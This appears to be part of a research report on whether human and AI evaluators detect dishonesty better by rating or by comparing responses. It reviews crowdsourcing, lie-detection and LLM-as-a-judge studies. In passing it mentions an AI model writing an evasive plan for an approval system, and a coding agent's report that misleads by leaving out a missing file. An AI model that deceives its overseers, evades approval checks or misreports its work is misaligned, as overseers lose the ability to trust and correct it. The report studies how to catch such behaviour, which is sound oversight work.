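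Individual workers were also inconsistent. When they rated the same term again a few minutes to a few days later, 37% of the scores changed, by an average of 1.27 points. Scores were more likely to change when more time had passed between the two ratings.

Equal numbers of annotations do not mean equal work, though, because a worker doing best-worst scaling reads four terms and answers two questions, while a worker giving a rating judges one term. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that they did not measure mental effort. In their study, best-worst scaling gave more reliable results for the same number of annotations, but this may be partly because each annotation collects more information.

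*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether summaries agree with the articles they summarise. This quality is much closer to honesty, although an inconsistent summary can still be an honest mistake. The researchers took 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DM and XSum, and had four models summarise every article. Online workers either rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least consistent of the four.

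The team measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They also calculated split-half reliability for the models' overall scores. They tried two refinements, a ten-point rating scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers also rated the gap between the best and worst summaries.

| Format | Agreement on summaries, CNN/DM | Agreement on summaries, XSum | Reliability of model scores, CNN/DM | Reliability of model scores, XSum |
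|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling with a gap rating | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DM, best-worst scaling nearly doubled the reliability of the models' scores. On XSum it made little difference, and ordinary ratings were slightly more reliable. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the CNN/DM summaries being mostly accurate. Many got a 4 or a 5, and the four models' averages all lay between 3.86 and 4.02, so the ratings hardly separated them, while best-worst scaling made workers choose between summaries. On XSum the averages ran from 2.79 to 3.43, and workers could see the differences without being made to choose.

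Honesty ratings could easily cluster in the same way if most of a model's reports are honest and the dishonest ones look honest. A ranking format might then separate models that ratings cannot. Ranking would be less useful for deciding whether a particular report is dishonest, because agreement on individual summaries was at most 0.31 in every format. The reliability of the model scores is also a correlation across only four models, so it could change a lot with a different set of models.

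In two studies of images, people also agreed more when they compared than when they rated. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways and agreed more when comparing for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and the quality being judged. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who judged image captions agreed more when comparing, even after the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons.

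### Lawyers, criteria lists and length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested paired comparison against scoring with a list of criteria, the most detailed kind of absolute rating. They gave 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, AI-written answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a court order.

The researchers needed a standard of quality that did not come from either format, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels. They told it to make each answer's depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task, or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

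Yang and colleagues used two measures of how well each format recovered the intended order. The win rate is the share of individual pairs in which the higher-level answer won or got the higher score, with a tie counted as half. It was 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for criteria scores, where guessing would give 0.5. For the rank correlation, they combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. A perfect match gives 1, a swap of two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and random orders average 0. The mean over 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for criteria scores. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgment against 4.73 for criteria scoring.

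The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 exaggerates how much better an individual lawyer does when comparing. Each pair of levels got about 17 comparisons per task. If every lawyer independently had a 67% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 17 would choose it 93% of the time. Combining criteria scores also reduces random error, but if the criteria measure something other than the intended quality, adding more lawyers cannot correct that.

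These criteria did not separate the three levels well. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The better answer got more points in 13% to 14% of cases and fewer in 11% to 12%. The result is therefore evidence against these lists of criteria more than against rating in general. No lawyer gave an answer a single overall score, which would have matched the overall preference recorded in the paired comparisons more closely.

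The study also can't show which format is more reliable, because the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers and only three comparisons of identical pairs overlapped. The researchers could still check whether a lawyer preferred the same quality level as most of the others who judged that task, which happened in 66.2% of comparisons.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in AI judges. All eight they tested had higher win rates when comparing than when rating. The table shows four of them.

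| Evaluator | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, criteria scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

The win rates for criteria scores are below 0.5, so these judges tended to give the weaker answers higher totals. GPT-5.4 did this because the lists prescribe penalties for faults such as irrelevant or invented material. Better answers earned more points but also lost more, which roughly cancelled out the gain. Without penalties, GPT-5.4's average score was higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the lawyers, removing penalties made little difference.

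Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.890 and the lawyers scored 0.669, but a program that always picked the longer answer would have scored 0.993. The "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones, so an evaluator could score well without judging their content.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of the pairs again with the length difference reversed. The researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter before. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but after the reversal they preferred it in only 43.7%.

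The researchers split the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q, on the assumption that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

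Some of this may be good judgment, since longer legal answers can contain more useful analysis and the new versions may have been better in ways other than length. The lawyers also did not score the lengthened answers against the criteria, so the test does not show whether comparing makes people more sensitive to length than rating does. Benton and Gallacher found no sign that it does in the essays they studied, where length had about the same relationship with scores from comparisons as with the principal examiner's marks.

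### When evaluators agree on the wrong thing

Split-half reliability and alpha only compare evaluators with each other, and SSR only measures how precisely their choices determine the scores. None of them would show it if every evaluator had chosen the longer of two reports as the more honest.

Real judges can respond to the same cues even when those cues are less obvious than this one. Benton and Gallacher describe a 1996 study by Alastair Pollitt and Neil Murray in which judges compared videos from an English speaking test. Pollitt and Murray found that the candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities had some influence on the judges. Unlike a reliability figure, an experiment that deliberately adds distractors can show how strongly such cues affect comparisons and ratings.

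Combining judgments makes a shared error worse. It works well when each evaluator is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. Under those conditions, if each evaluator has a 67% chance of being right, a majority of 17 has a 93% chance. After Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, the lawyers preferred the excellent answer only 43.7% of the time, and a majority of 17 such judgments would choose it in only 30% of cases. Similarly, if most evaluators find a confident report slightly more believable than a candid one, a panel will choose the confident report more often than a single evaluator would.

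## Does a truthful comparison help people detect lies?

Seeing a truthful statement for comparison has helped people detect lies in some experiments and not in others. Researchers usually tell some people to lie and others to be truthful, then count how often judges correctly identify which statements are lies. Judges do only slightly better than guessing. These studies concern deliberate deception, but by people rather than AI systems, and mostly by people who were told to lie.

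### One statement at a time

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of just under a minute from 16 strangers. The judges had no special training for the task, no lie detector and no time to look for evidence. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61.3% of truths but only 47.6% of lies. Police officers, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than other people who judged the same messages.

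Judges identify truths more accurately than lies because of truth bias, the tendency to believe what people say. Out of 100 truths and 100 lies, the average judge would believe 61 of the truths and 52 of the lies, calling 57% of the statements truthful when only half were.

Truth bias explains little of the low overall accuracy, though. Bond and DePaulo estimated the judges' average sensitivity (d′) at 0.24, so honest and deceptive messages made very similar impressions on them. At that sensitivity, removing the bias would raise accuracy only from 54.4% to 54.8%. Removing it would matter more to someone who wants to stop lies, because judges would catch 55% of them instead of 48%. But they would also wrongly doubt 45% of truths instead of 39%.

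Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because doing so implies the speaker is a liar. Speakers also work at appearing honest, which may account for some of the bias toward believing them. The bias could be stronger in everyday life, where people accept much of what they hear without thinking about it, than in an experiment that makes them give a verdict.

Most of these studies used equal numbers of lies and truths. If only 10% of statements were lies and people judged them the same way, about 12% of their "lie" verdicts would be correct.

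### Three ways to add a truth

An experimenter can show a judge two people, one lying and one telling the truth, and ask which one is lying. If both describe the same event, the judge can check one account against the other. But some people sound nervous or vague even when they are honest, and comparing two different people doesn't control for that.

Showing one person's lie beside the same person's truth better controls for the speaker's usual nervousness or vagueness, because it affects both statements. In theory, judges with a d′ of 0.24 would pick out the lie 57% of the time if the errors in their two impressions were independent, and 59% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Judges also have to name one statement as the lie, so truth bias cannot lead them to believe both.

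A truthful baseline leaves more room for bias. The judge first sees a statement they know is true, then decides whether a new statement from the same person is true. They learn how this person sounds when honest, but they still have to decide how big a change is suspicious.

Bond and DePaulo found only four samples in which people chose between one person's lie and the same person's truth. They grouped these with samples in which judges had seen the speaker beforehand or had judged the same speaker at least eight times, so the group's averages do not isolate the effect of choosing between two statements. In 21 experimental comparisons they found, judges with prior exposure to the speaker were correct 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges without it.

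In *Baseline Familiarity in Lie Detection*, Feeley, deTurck and Young (1995) showed observers zero, one, two or four truthful samples related to the case before asking them to judge statements. The more samples observers saw, the more accurate they were and the more statements they judged truthful.

This extra trust can make people miss more lies even when their overall accuracy improves. Bond and DePaulo also compared whole studies, adjusting for other differences such as whether judges could see the speaker. Judges with exposure were right 54.6% of the time and called 61.9% of statements truthful, compared with 53.1% and 55.3% for other judges. If half the statements were lies, these averages imply that judges with exposure caught about 43% of lies and the others caught about 48%. These estimates are rough because the averages for accuracy and trust come from partly different studies.

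### Baselines on a comparable subject

Some police interviewers begin with small talk and then watch for changes in behaviour when they turn to the crime. But honest people also behave differently when the conversation becomes serious. Psychologists have therefore proposed comparing the doubtful statement with a comparable truth baseline, a true statement that resembles it in subject, stakes and mental effort.

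In *Observers’ performance at evaluating truthfulness*, Caso, Palena and colleagues describe a murder case in which police could confirm only what the suspect said about his morning. It later emerged that he had met the victim in the afternoon and killed her. Two psychologists analysed the recorded interrogation and found that his behaviour had changed between the true and false parts of his account.

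Caso and colleagues tested the idea with video interviews. The speakers had done a series of tasks, such as finding a key and opening a safe-deposit box. They then met a stranger and did a few more, including swapping one memory stick for another. In the baseline part of the interview, everyone spoke truthfully about either the earlier tasks or something unrelated, such as their last year at work. Half the speakers then lied about the later tasks. Observers knew that the baseline was true and judged whether the rest was. They were right 56.5% of the time when the baseline was about the earlier tasks and 47.4% when it was about something unrelated, and showed truth bias in both conditions.

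Every observer saw some kind of baseline, so the experiment cannot show that a baseline is better than none. The two groups also watched different sets of ten interviews, so some of the nine-point gap may come from differences between the speakers.

Glynis Bogaard and various co-authors tested whether observers judge honesty better when they can compare a statement with a baseline, a comparable truthful statement by the same person. In *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* (2022), raters coded the details in each statement. Truths were more detailed than the baseline and lies were less detailed, significantly so for spatial, visual and action details. Yet seeing the baseline did not make untrained observers more accurate. In *Detecting deception using comparable truth baselines* (2023), seeing the baseline made observers worse at recognising truths and no better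 at recognising lies. Greater suspicion alone cannot explain this, because it would also have helped them catch more lies.

In *Breaking the truth bias* (Bogaard, Nieuwkamp and Colwell, 2025), eyewitnesses to a mock crime gave honest or deceptive answers in a structured interview. Laypeople detected deception more accurately and showed less truth bias when they had a comparable truthful account. Police officers did not improve and stayed at chance level.

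Results also vary when researchers look for differences in detail in the statements themselves. In *The impact of model statements on verbal differences between truth and lies* (2026), a truthful baseline helped separate truths from lies when people wrote their statements, but a second experiment with spoken statements did not replicate this.

Having a known truth from the same person for comparison has sometimes raised accuracy, but not reliably. One reason may be that a change from the baseline does not by itself indicate a lie. In the 2022 experiments, truths and lies both differed from the baseline, but in opposite directions, so an observer who treated any change as suspicious would have doubted honest speakers too. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that future studies try giving people specific guidance on how to use the available cues.

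### Scales and the option to say "unsure"

Most judges in this research answer "lie" or "truth", but some rate honesty on a scale. Earlier reviews suggested that judges using scales show considerable skill, rating truths and lies about one standard deviation apart on average. Bond and DePaulo reviewed many more studies and found a gap of only 0.34 standard deviations for scales, slightly less than the 0.41 they calculated for lie-or-truth verdicts.

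In *Assessing Deception Detection Accuracy with Dichotomous Truth-Lie Judgments and Continuous Scaling*, Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010) compared these two formats in an experiment with 140 participants. They concluded that the difference in accuracy was "largely illusory" and came from differences in how much the answers varied. A standardised gap is the average difference divided by the spread of the answers, so the same average difference produces a larger gap when answers vary less. If truths score 0.3 points higher than lies, the gap is 0.2 standard deviations when the spread is 1.5 points and 0.6 when the spread is 0.5. With both formats, accuracy was slightly above chance, truth bias persisted, and participants judged truths more accurately than lies.

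People might also believe speakers because they are unsure and have to give some answer. If so, an "unsure" option should reduce truth bias. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Are You Hiding Something From Me?*, tested this with 79 students. The speakers, recruited on a London street, told a supposed film director their first impressions of the people in two countries, only one of which they had visited. About half the students had to answer "lie" or "truth", while the others could also say they were unsure.

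The option to answer "unsure" made no difference to accuracy, but it increased truth bias among the definite verdicts. "Lie" verdicts fell from 46% without the option to 33% with it, apparently because some students who would have called a statement a lie said they were unsure instead. "Truthful" verdicts fell only from 54% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance.

When this format is used to flag dishonest statements, an "unsure" answer is therefore a reason to check the statement again, especially since students chose it more often for lies than for truths. Raters who suspect a lie in a paired comparison could similarly choose a tie option, but Street and Richardson's experiment did not include comparisons.

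### Weak cues

Liars do not avoid eye contact, though people across the world say they do. False beliefs like this one could explain why people are poor at detecting lies. Another possible explanation is that liars and truth-tellers behave too similarly for anyone to separate them well. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested these two explanations against each other by combining studies of how liars behave with studies of what makes judges suspicious.

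Eye contact had only a weak correlation with people's verdicts (−0.15), whatever they believe about it. Their suspicion was more strongly correlated with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) a speaker seemed. They also tended to suspect speakers who gave few details. The amount of detail had a correlation of −0.37 with judgments of deception and −0.20 with actual deception, so judges were right to associate fewer details with lying, though the clue was weak.

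Across many such cues, the behaviour that made judges suspicious largely matched the behaviour that went with lying. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that their accuracy is low mainly because the available cues are weak. They think that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching judges which cues to trust.

The choice of format may not help much by itself. Comparing a statement with an honest one from the same speaker can make a small drop in detail easier to notice, because judges can see how much detail that speaker usually gives. If the lie matches the truth in detail and every other respect, judges will have to guess in either format.

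Weak cues may not be the whole explanation, because careful measurement can pick up differences that observers miss. Bogaard's raters found differences in detail that did not help observers. In *Face, Voice, and Body in Detecting Deceit*, Ekman, O'Sullivan and colleagues used two kinds of smile and voice pitch to classify 31 people as lying or truthful, with 86% accuracy. The group was small, but this accuracy is far above what observers usually achieve.

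### From speakers to written AI output

Ekman and colleagues' method relies on smiles and vocal pitch, so it cannot be applied to written AI output. Findings that depend on nervousness cannot be applied either. In Bond and DePaulo's data, for example, people who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest on video whether or not they were lying. Part of the benefit of seeing a speaker beforehand may come from learning their normal manner, which has no exact equivalent in a written report.

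Losing the speaker's face and voice may not reduce accuracy much. In the experiments Bond and DePaulo collected, people who read transcripts separated lies from truths about as well as people who heard the speaker, and better than people who watched video without sound. This suggests that most of the usable information was in the words.

The wording of a statement may give different clues to dishonesty when a language model writes it. A person who invents an experience has to make up details that an honest person can remember, while a language model can easily add plausible detail to a false account. The evasive plan that GPT-5.5 wrote for the approval system was detailed and consistent. An evaluator who has learned to trust detailed accounts could therefore be worse at judging AI output than human statements.

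Truth bias could also carry over to AI outputs, though perhaps more weakly. People may be less reluctant to accuse a program of dishonesty than to call a person a liar, and people who read transcripts judged messages less truthful than did people who saw and heard the speaker. The findings on scales and "unsure" answers seem more likely to transfer, since they concern how evaluators express their doubts.

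In the missing-file example, a truthful baseline could be the coding agent's report on an earlier job that someone had checked in full. If that report listed every file the agent had read and response A listed none, the evaluator might wonder why. The baseline would not help if the agent's reports always sounded the same.

Response B is much more useful than such a baseline because it describes the same job as response A and contradicts it on a point that the evaluator can check. The baselines in these experiments only showed how someone spoke when they were honest about something else. Judges also had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo point out that in everyday life people usually discover lies through physical evidence or other people, often days or weeks later. The small and uneven gains from baselines are therefore a poor guide to how much a second account of the same work, and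 time to check it, could help an evaluator.

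## Are AI judges more accurate when they compare two responses?

AI judges are usually more accurate when they compare two responses, but the advantage is often smaller than it first looks. All eight AI judges in Yang and colleagues' legal study did better when comparing, and several other experiments had similar results. Part of the gap comes from ties, which arise when a judge gives two responses the same score, and some weaker judges do better when they score. These experiments measured answer quality, simulated landings, knowledge of party manifestos and faithfulness to a document, but not dishonesty.

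### How a judge's reply becomes a preference

When an AI judge scores responses A and B from the missing-file example in separate prompts, a program selects the response with the higher score. The program can compare either the scores the judge prints or the weighted averages of the judge's possible scores.

Suppose the judge rates honesty from 1 to 9. For response A, it assigns a 55% probability to a score of 6 and 45% to a 5. For response B, it assigns 55% to a 6 and 45% to a 7. The most likely score is 6 for both, so the responses tie if the judge reports only that score. The probability-weighted average is 5.55 for A and 6.45 for B, so B ranks higher on that measure.

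To offset any preference for a response's position, Qian and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and average the results:

p(A beats B) = ½ × [p(judge picks A when A is first) + p(judge picks A when B is first)]

If the judge picks A with 80% probability when A comes first and 30% when B comes first, the average is 55%, a slight preference for A. A program given only the judge's letter answers would get "A" from one order and "B" from the other, and would have to record a tie.

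### How much of the gap is ties?

AI judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Liusie, Manakul and Gales made an early case for having these judges compare texts instead of scoring them in *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023). They found that comparison was simple and effective, but that judges often had strong position biases.

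Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much the result depends on reading the probabilities. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A correct preference earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The table shows accuracy when the judges answered without first writing out their reasoning.

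| Judge | Scoring, most likely score | Scoring, weighted average | Comparing, most likely answer | Comparing, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

With printed answers, GPT-4o was 5.7 percentage points more accurate when comparing two responses than when rating each one separately. With weighted averages, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, mostly because the averages broke ties between ratings. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and its weighted averages ordered 72% of those pairs correctly. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking the ties added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points, to rating accuracy. That is nearly all of its rise from 84.0% to 88.0%.

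A finer scale did not help on its own. When Wang and colleagues moved from a 9-point to a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. Perhaps the judge mostly used a few numbers on the scale. When the researchers instead rounded its weighted average score to the nearest whole number on the 99-point scale, only 3% of pairs tied and accuracy was 86.5%.

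The three smaller judges were more accurate when scoring responses than when comparing them. Writing out their reasoning first raised their comparison accuracy to between 63.9% and 74.2%, still below their best results from scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to make use of two responses at once. Written reasoning also made the score probabilities more concentrated, because the judge had usually settled on a verdict before giving a number. The average then carried little more information than the printed score.

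### Tests against an outside standard

RewardBench's labels come from people's judgments of which response is better. Two 2026 studies instead used standards that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a response.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, assess 2,046 text descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land. The simulator calculates a reward for each flight, which gave Yu a correct order for the descriptions. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared some of them in pairs in both orders, and ranked all the descriptions within each of 279 groups. Yu preregistered the analysis.

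Flash-Lite put 57.1% of pairs in the right order when scoring and 65.2% when comparing, with ties counted as half. Flash got 55.3% and 66.0% right. Yu estimates the advantage of comparing at 8.2 percentage points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and 9.9 for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Ranking a whole group did about as well as comparing pairs. Yu had predicted a smaller gap for Flash, the stronger judge, but the gap was larger because Flash tended to give extreme scores. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

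As a result, about half of the pairs tied when the judges scored them. Where the scores differed, they ordered the responses correctly about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, only a few points below the accuracy of comparison. Those pairs were probably easier than average, so comparison may still have had an advantage on them. However, Yu used only the printed scores, not weighted averages. If weighted averages had ordered Flash's tied pairs correctly 60% of the time, they would have added 5 points to its scoring accuracy and closed about half the gap with comparison.

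The reward was also an imperfect standard. Judges that ranked the descriptions always put a safe outcome above a crash, but they agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time when comparing a completed landing with a flight that ran out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on the pad, but the simulator withheld its bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. Nobody had told the judges about that rule, so some of their "errors" were reasonable answers to the question they had been asked.

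In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven language models about eight political parties in Japan and South Korea. In one task, the models chose one of four levels to describe how much a party emphasized a policy issue. In another, they picked which of a country's four main parties emphasized the issue most and which emphasized it least. The researchers compared the answers with a database in which trained coders had recorded how much of each party's election manifesto covered each issue. The models did not see the manifestos, so the study tested what they knew, whereas a judge normally assesses a text in front of it.

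The models named the party with the most emphasis 58.1% of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22.2% at best. They chose the correct level for a single party only 22.4% of the time, below the 37.9% they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority".

The models' placements were too high overall: they called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true share was 33.7%. The placements still reflected much of the correct order. In 36 cases where a model's own placements put one party on top, that party was correct 52.8% of the time. Answers to the direct question were correct 60.0% of the time on the same cases, a difference that could easily be chance.

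Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order of the parties from their training text, which often compares how much parties care about welfare but rarely gives the share of a manifesto devoted to it. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy on single parties rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts.

An AI judge could likewise rank reports correctly by honesty but score them all so high that a fixed cut-off misses the dishonest ones. Examples of what each score means might help.

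### Faithfulness to a document

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, tested both formats on faithfulness to a source, a quality closer to honesty. They took 100 extracts from Romanian government documents and had Gemini write a question about each. Gemini then answered each question twice, once with the extract and once from memory. Two native speakers picked the answer that was more faithful to the extract, and the researchers measured how often AI judges agreed with them. The researchers also ran the judges on an English dataset.

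The judges scored each answer from 0 to 10, compared the two answers, or split each answer into statements and checked each one. In the last method, an answer's score is the share of its statements that the extract supports.

| Judge and language | Scoring each answer | Comparing two answers | Checking each statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Romanian | 86% | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Romanian | 82% | 81% | 84% |
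| Gemini 3 Flash, Romanian | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 85% | 88% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 86% | 85% | 98% |

On faithfulness, scoring and comparing were never more than three points apart. Comparison helped more with judging whether an answer was relevant to the user's question, beating scoring in five of the six tests and by as much as 12 points. It may have helped less with faithfulness because the judge could check an answer against the source extract in either format, so seeing a second answer added little.

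Checking each statement was more accurate than both other formats every time, by 2 to 12 points over the better of them. Since this is a form of absolute rating, rating more carefully improved accuracy more than adding a second response for comparison did. However, it would not catch a report that misleads only by leaving something out, such as the shortened version of response A.

The flawed answers in this study were also honest mistakes, since the model that wrote them did not have the document. Their errors were probably more obvious than those in a report by a model that had the facts and avoided stating them. Gemini models both wrote and judged the answers, so Creanga and Dinu caution that some of the agreement may come from judges favouring their own style.

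### Order effects, changed answers and cycles

An AI judge may give a different verdict when it compares the same two responses again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, pick the better response in 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. Both judges gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the pairs, but on one pair GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up only 44% of the time.

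Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, which may have caused some of these changes. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response in 21 of the 29 pairs, although Yagubyan notes that a preference for its own writing could partly explain this. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

The pairs were deliberately close, with both responses averaging above 9 out of 10. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single pair of scores would therefore also have been an unreliable guide to which response was better. Yagubyan concludes that comparison exaggerates differences that barely exist. That may be right for the pairs on which verdicts kept changing, but when a judge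 picks the same response 50 times out of 50, it may have detected a small, real difference that scores bunched near the top of the scale do not show. The study had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so it could not test whether such differences were real.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. In a cycle, a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best response. Single scores cannot form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in groups of three responses to the same instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found inconsistent preferences in 4.0% of cases when the three models that wrote the responses differed clearly in ability, and in 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% throughout, close to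 the 25% that random guessing would produce.

Order effects were a major cause of these cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the two responses reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when order didn't affect any of its choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applied different standards to different pairs, as a person might prefer one report for its detail and another for its tone.

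Cycles matter most when a developer ranks many models by comparing each with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models this way, using each as the baseline in turn, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout. A ranking of models by honesty could depend on the baseline in the same way.

### What the remedies can fix

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of random changes. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority of three trials raised this to about 90%, and a majority of 11 to 95%. On the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero also cut the share of minority verdicts, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

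Averaging a comparison over both orders can reduce the effects of position bias, but repeating it in the same order does not remove the bias. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing the order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of cycles, because the judge often had almost no preference left once the position bias cancelled out.

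Xu and colleagues also tested other changes to the prompt. A checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason first weakened its position bias but led to more cycles, and allowing it to declare a tie made both problems worse. A tie option is not always harmful, though, because Yu's judges could also answer that two descriptions were about equally good, and they still did better when comparing.

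To rank models, Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. They also designed a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength, so adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 matches instead of 19, with almost the same accuracy.

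Developers can also combine several judges and give the consistent ones more weight. In Qian and colleagues' method, the chance that judge k prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁ − v₂)/σₖ)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the responses' scores and σₖ is the judge's noise level. If the scores differ by 2, a judge with a noise level of 1 should prefer the better response 88% of the time, and a judge with a noise level of 4 only 62% of the time.

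Its results varied with the quality being judged. On a set of news summaries, weighting eight judges this way raised the correlation with human rankings of coherence from 0.539 to 0.574. For factual consistency, the quality closest to honesty, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.479 to 0.475. The weights correlated strongly with freedom from cycles for both qualities (0.90), but they correlated much better with agreement with people for coherence (0.84) than for factual consistency (0.54). A judge whose comparisons contain few cycles can still be wrong about which summary is more factually accurate.

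Reading the full set of probabilities is the most efficient of these remedies because it needs no extra calls to the judge. However, developers cannot access the probabilities of some commercial models. They can approximate them by asking for a score many times and averaging, but the repeated calls remove much of the efficiency advantage.

### When the judge does not know

None of these remedies gives a judge knowledge it lacks. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested GPT-4o on difficult pairs of responses, prompting it to write its own answer before comparing them. GPT-4o scored 56.57%, not far above guessing. Newer models are much more capable, but they still struggle with comparisons that require expert judgment.

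In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. To get dependable labels, they had researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgments in which researchers were strongly confident. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 60%. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even that result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

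*TASTE* measures research judgment and does not test models on rating each proposal alone, so it does not show whether they would do better or worse that way. It does show that comparing proposals side by side is not enough when a judge cannot tell good work from bad. The same could happen with reports on technical work. A judge that cannot tell whether 48 passing tests establish that some software is safe will struggle to say which of two reports overstates its safety, unless one report cites something the judge can check.

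## When does side-by-side comparison favour the more persuasive response?

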